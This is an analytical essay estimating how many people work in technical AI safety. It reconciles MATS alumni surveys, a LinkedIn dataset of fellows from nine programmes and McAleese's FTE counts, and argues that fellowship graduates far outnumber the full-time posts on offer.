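In autumn 2025, MATS reported that it had trained more than 450 researchers in three and a half years. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation RAND and other employers. (A later notice from MATS gives 446 fellows, so the 450 is either rounded up or includes a few people who weren't fellows.)

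MATS didn't say how many people finished before 2025, but its summer 2025 programme had 98 people. If the programme that winter was the same size, about 254 people finished before 2025, and 80% of 254 is 203. So the 200 people at named employers are probably almost everyone in the 80%.

Two hundred alumni would be a third of McAleese's technical total of 604, but some of them don't belong in that total. Neither of McAleese's tables lists RAND, the UK institute employs both governance and technical staff, and MATS also trains people for policy work. The 200 alumni would be 18% of the 1,093 FTEs in both tables combined.

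A third of the field would be a large share for a single programme. 80,000 Hours describes a survey of several hundred people in the field, run by the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. If MATS alumni made up a third of the field and all named MATS, they would account for more than half of that 60%, leaving little for university groups, introductory courses and career advice. Respondents may have named several projects, so this is only weak evidence that the field is larger than 604.

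The fellows still in training provide stronger evidence. Of the 98 people in the summer 2025 programme, 75 were continuing into a six-month extension at about the time McAleese put MATS at 20 FTEs. If all 75 worked full time, that figure is at least 55 FTEs too low, unless McAleese counted some of them at their mentors' organisations.

In an earlier survey, conducted in early to mid 2024, MATS received 72 replies from alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Only 1.4% were working on AI capabilities.

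The share among all alumni depends on the people who didn't reply:

share of all alumni = 0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × q

Here q is the share of non-respondents who were in alignment work. The result is 36% if none of them were, 63% if half were and 90% if all were. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is more likely below 78% than above it. By the same calculation, between 23% and 77% of alumni were employed or interning.

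The results may also not hold for later fellows. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. A critic replied that the fellows had got worse, and that by the end of a programme half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth programmes called this "somewhat true", but thought most fellows were very concerned about the risk. If the critic is right, many recent alumni would fail Hilton's rule on motive even if they work at a safety organisation.

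MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An analysis of the results treats them as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to respond. Neither column of its table is credible enough to use. One puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 83% to 100% for every group of fellows, while the text of the analysis puts it at 50% to over 80%. The other implies that about 86 of 106 respondents were at frontier labs, almost as many people as McAleese's 90 technical safety staff at four companies.

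The independent researchers in the 2024 survey are useful for checking McAleese's 2025 total, however, because that table names only two individuals. If 29% of the 254 earlier alumni were still independent in 2025, there would be 74 of them. If none of the people who did not answer the survey were independent, there would be 34. Adding either figure and the 55 fellows in the extension, all from one programme, would raise McAleese's total from 604 to between about 690 and 730.

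### Alumni of nine fellowships

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. Clay chose programmes that could lead directly to a job, including some in policy and one in journalism.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
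| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| **All nine** | **647** | **12.4%** | **11.1%** |

Clay estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Another estimate, given in reply to a comment, was that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay didn't break the figures down by company or city.

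Clay produced the 80% by extracting data with AI tools and judging by eye, without a formal definition, whether each person worked in AI safety. The profiles include current participants, who are in the field by definition. They cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has moved to another career has less reason to do so. Clay called the result directional but found its agreement with MATS's own 80% encouraging. That agreement is weak evidence, since a third of the profiles are from MATS. Zurek doubted that the share across all such fellowships was much above 80% and saw several reasons it might be lower, especially at short or remote programmes.

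Even with these doubts, the dataset is hard to reconcile with McAleese's tables. Eighty per cent of 647 is 518 people, equivalent to 47% of the combined 1,093 FTEs. Clay thought the profiles covered at most about half of all alumni, and they do cover about half of MATS alumni (218 of roughly 450), so there should be about 650 more alumni whom Clay didn't find.

| Share of the other 650 still in the field | Alumni in the field | Compared with McAleese's 1,093 |
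|---|---|---|
| None | 518 | 47% |
| 40% | 778 | 71% |
| 80% | 1,038 | 95% |

The last row leaves almost no room for people who entered the field in any other way, including everyone who was already in it when MATS started in 2021. The likely explanations are that the alumni missing from LinkedIn left the field much more often than the others, and that McAleese's tables are well short of the true total. Some alumni work at organisations that McAleese didn't list, and some work part time, so a headcount of alumni will always exceed their FTEs.

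### What 2,000 fellows a year would imply

Zurek's post gives no source for the 2,000 to 2,500 and doesn't list the programmes included. Zurek says many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the figure probably doesn't come mainly from open introductory courses. Zurek separately guessed that the number of governance fellowship graduates each year is "in the mid-hundreds". If the total includes 500 of these, 1,500 to 2,000 technical fellows remain. The table below uses the widest range, 1,500 to 2,500.

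| Share who get full-time technical posts | Posts for 1,500 fellows | Posts for 2,500 fellows | Growth of a field of 604 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (MATS's and Clay's share still in the field) | 1,200 | 2,000 | 199–331% |
| 49% (employed or interning in the 2024 survey) | 735 | 1,225 | 122–203% |
| 23% (the same, if no non-respondent had a post) | 345 | 575 | 57–95% |
| 10% | 150 | 250 | 25–41% |
| 5% | 75 | 125 | 12–21% |

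The field had been growing by roughly 18% to 35% a year, which for 604 people means 109 to 211 more each year. Filling those places would take only 4% to 14% of fellows. If a tenth of existing researchers also left each year, about 60 more places would open, and filling them all would take 7% to 18% of fellows.

MATS alone could fill most of these places. Its winter, summer and autumn programmes all finished in 2026. If each had 120 fellows, there would be 360 in total. If 49% of them found posts, the field would gain 176 people, and if 80% did, it would gain 288, more than the whole field was adding in a year. Another 1,640 to 2,140 people would be finishing other programmes at the same time.

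Even if McAleese's count is too low, plausible corrections wouldn't add enough vacancies to explain the discrepancy. A field of 1,200 growing by 35% a year would add 420 people, enough for 17% to 28% of the fellows. To hire 80% of them at that growth rate, the field would need about 3,400 to 5,700 people. The lower end is compatible with 80,000 Hours' "few thousand", but that figure includes people working on many risks besides alignment. The growth rates are also from before 2026, and hiring may have sped up since.

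Repeat attendance explains less. In Clay's data, 12.4% of fellows had already done another fellowship, so 2,500 fellows would include roughly 2,190 new people. Clay warned that people often leave less competitive programmes off their LinkedIn profiles, so the true share of repeats is probably higher. Even if a third had done one before, about 1,670 would still be new. Repeat attendance also delays people's move into full-time jobs. A commenter on Clay's post suggested that changing careers takes one fellowship for some people and two for others.

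That leaves the possibility that most fellows don't get full-time posts, at least not soon. They can still do a good deal of research in the meantime. If 1,500 to 2,500 people worked full time for three months, they would contribute 375 to 625 FTEs over a year, about as much as everyone in McAleese's technical table. If they worked one day a week for those three months, the figure would be 75 to 125. An organisation count can easily miss this work, because the people doing it change every few months.

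Training programmes can also distort a count by city. In an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd recommended that people who can't move permanently spend about three months at a programme in the Bay Area or London and then go home. A count made during the programme would place them in the Bay Area or London, and a count made a month after it ended might miss them altogether.

### The shortage of senior researchers

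Interviews with employers support the view that there are fewer jobs than fellows. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described a shortage of senior people to supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations turn down promising candidates even when they have money to hire. They prefer people who can work independently from the start, and some found three months too short to judge whether a fellow can do that.

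Suppose a fifth of the 604 people in McAleese's table can supervise, and each takes on one or two new researchers a year. This limit would allow about 120 to 240 junior posts a year, enough for 5% to 16% of 1,500 to 2,500 fellows. Nobody has measured either assumption, but the result is close to the 4% to 14% implied by the field's growth. If the field had 1,200 people, the same assumptions would give 10% to 32%.

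The interviews aren't independent of the programmes, since MATS has an interest in showing that the field needs more training, but other accounts agree with them. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* also describes research managers as hard to find, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. The field has more applicants than it can place, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain its slow growth.

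*New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* found the same mismatch outside research. In 25 interviews in 2026, experienced professionals and employers described hundreds of applications for single posts, including 670 for one special projects job, while positions stayed open for months. One employer said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked immediately qualified. Excessive caution in hiring could therefore be part of the problem, as well as a lack of supervisors. Teichman also found that some larger organisations had capacity for more people but couldn't get approval for the posts.

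The shortage is weaker evidence about whether McAleese's count is too low. Professors supervise junior researchers as part of their job, so if the list omits hundreds of academics, it also omits many potential supervisors. But most professors train their own doctoral students and don't hire from fellowships, so the employers Teichman interviewed could be short of senior staff even if the wider field had plenty.

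The evidence best fits a moderate undercount of researchers and a low rate of employment among fellows. If the field had 900 technical researchers in 2025, grew by 25% a year and lost 10% of its people a year, it would have about 315 openings a year. Even if fellows filled every opening, only 13% to 21% of them would get one. Many of the others could still truthfully say in a survey that they work on AI safety, because they are independent researchers, doctoral students or fellows on their next programme.
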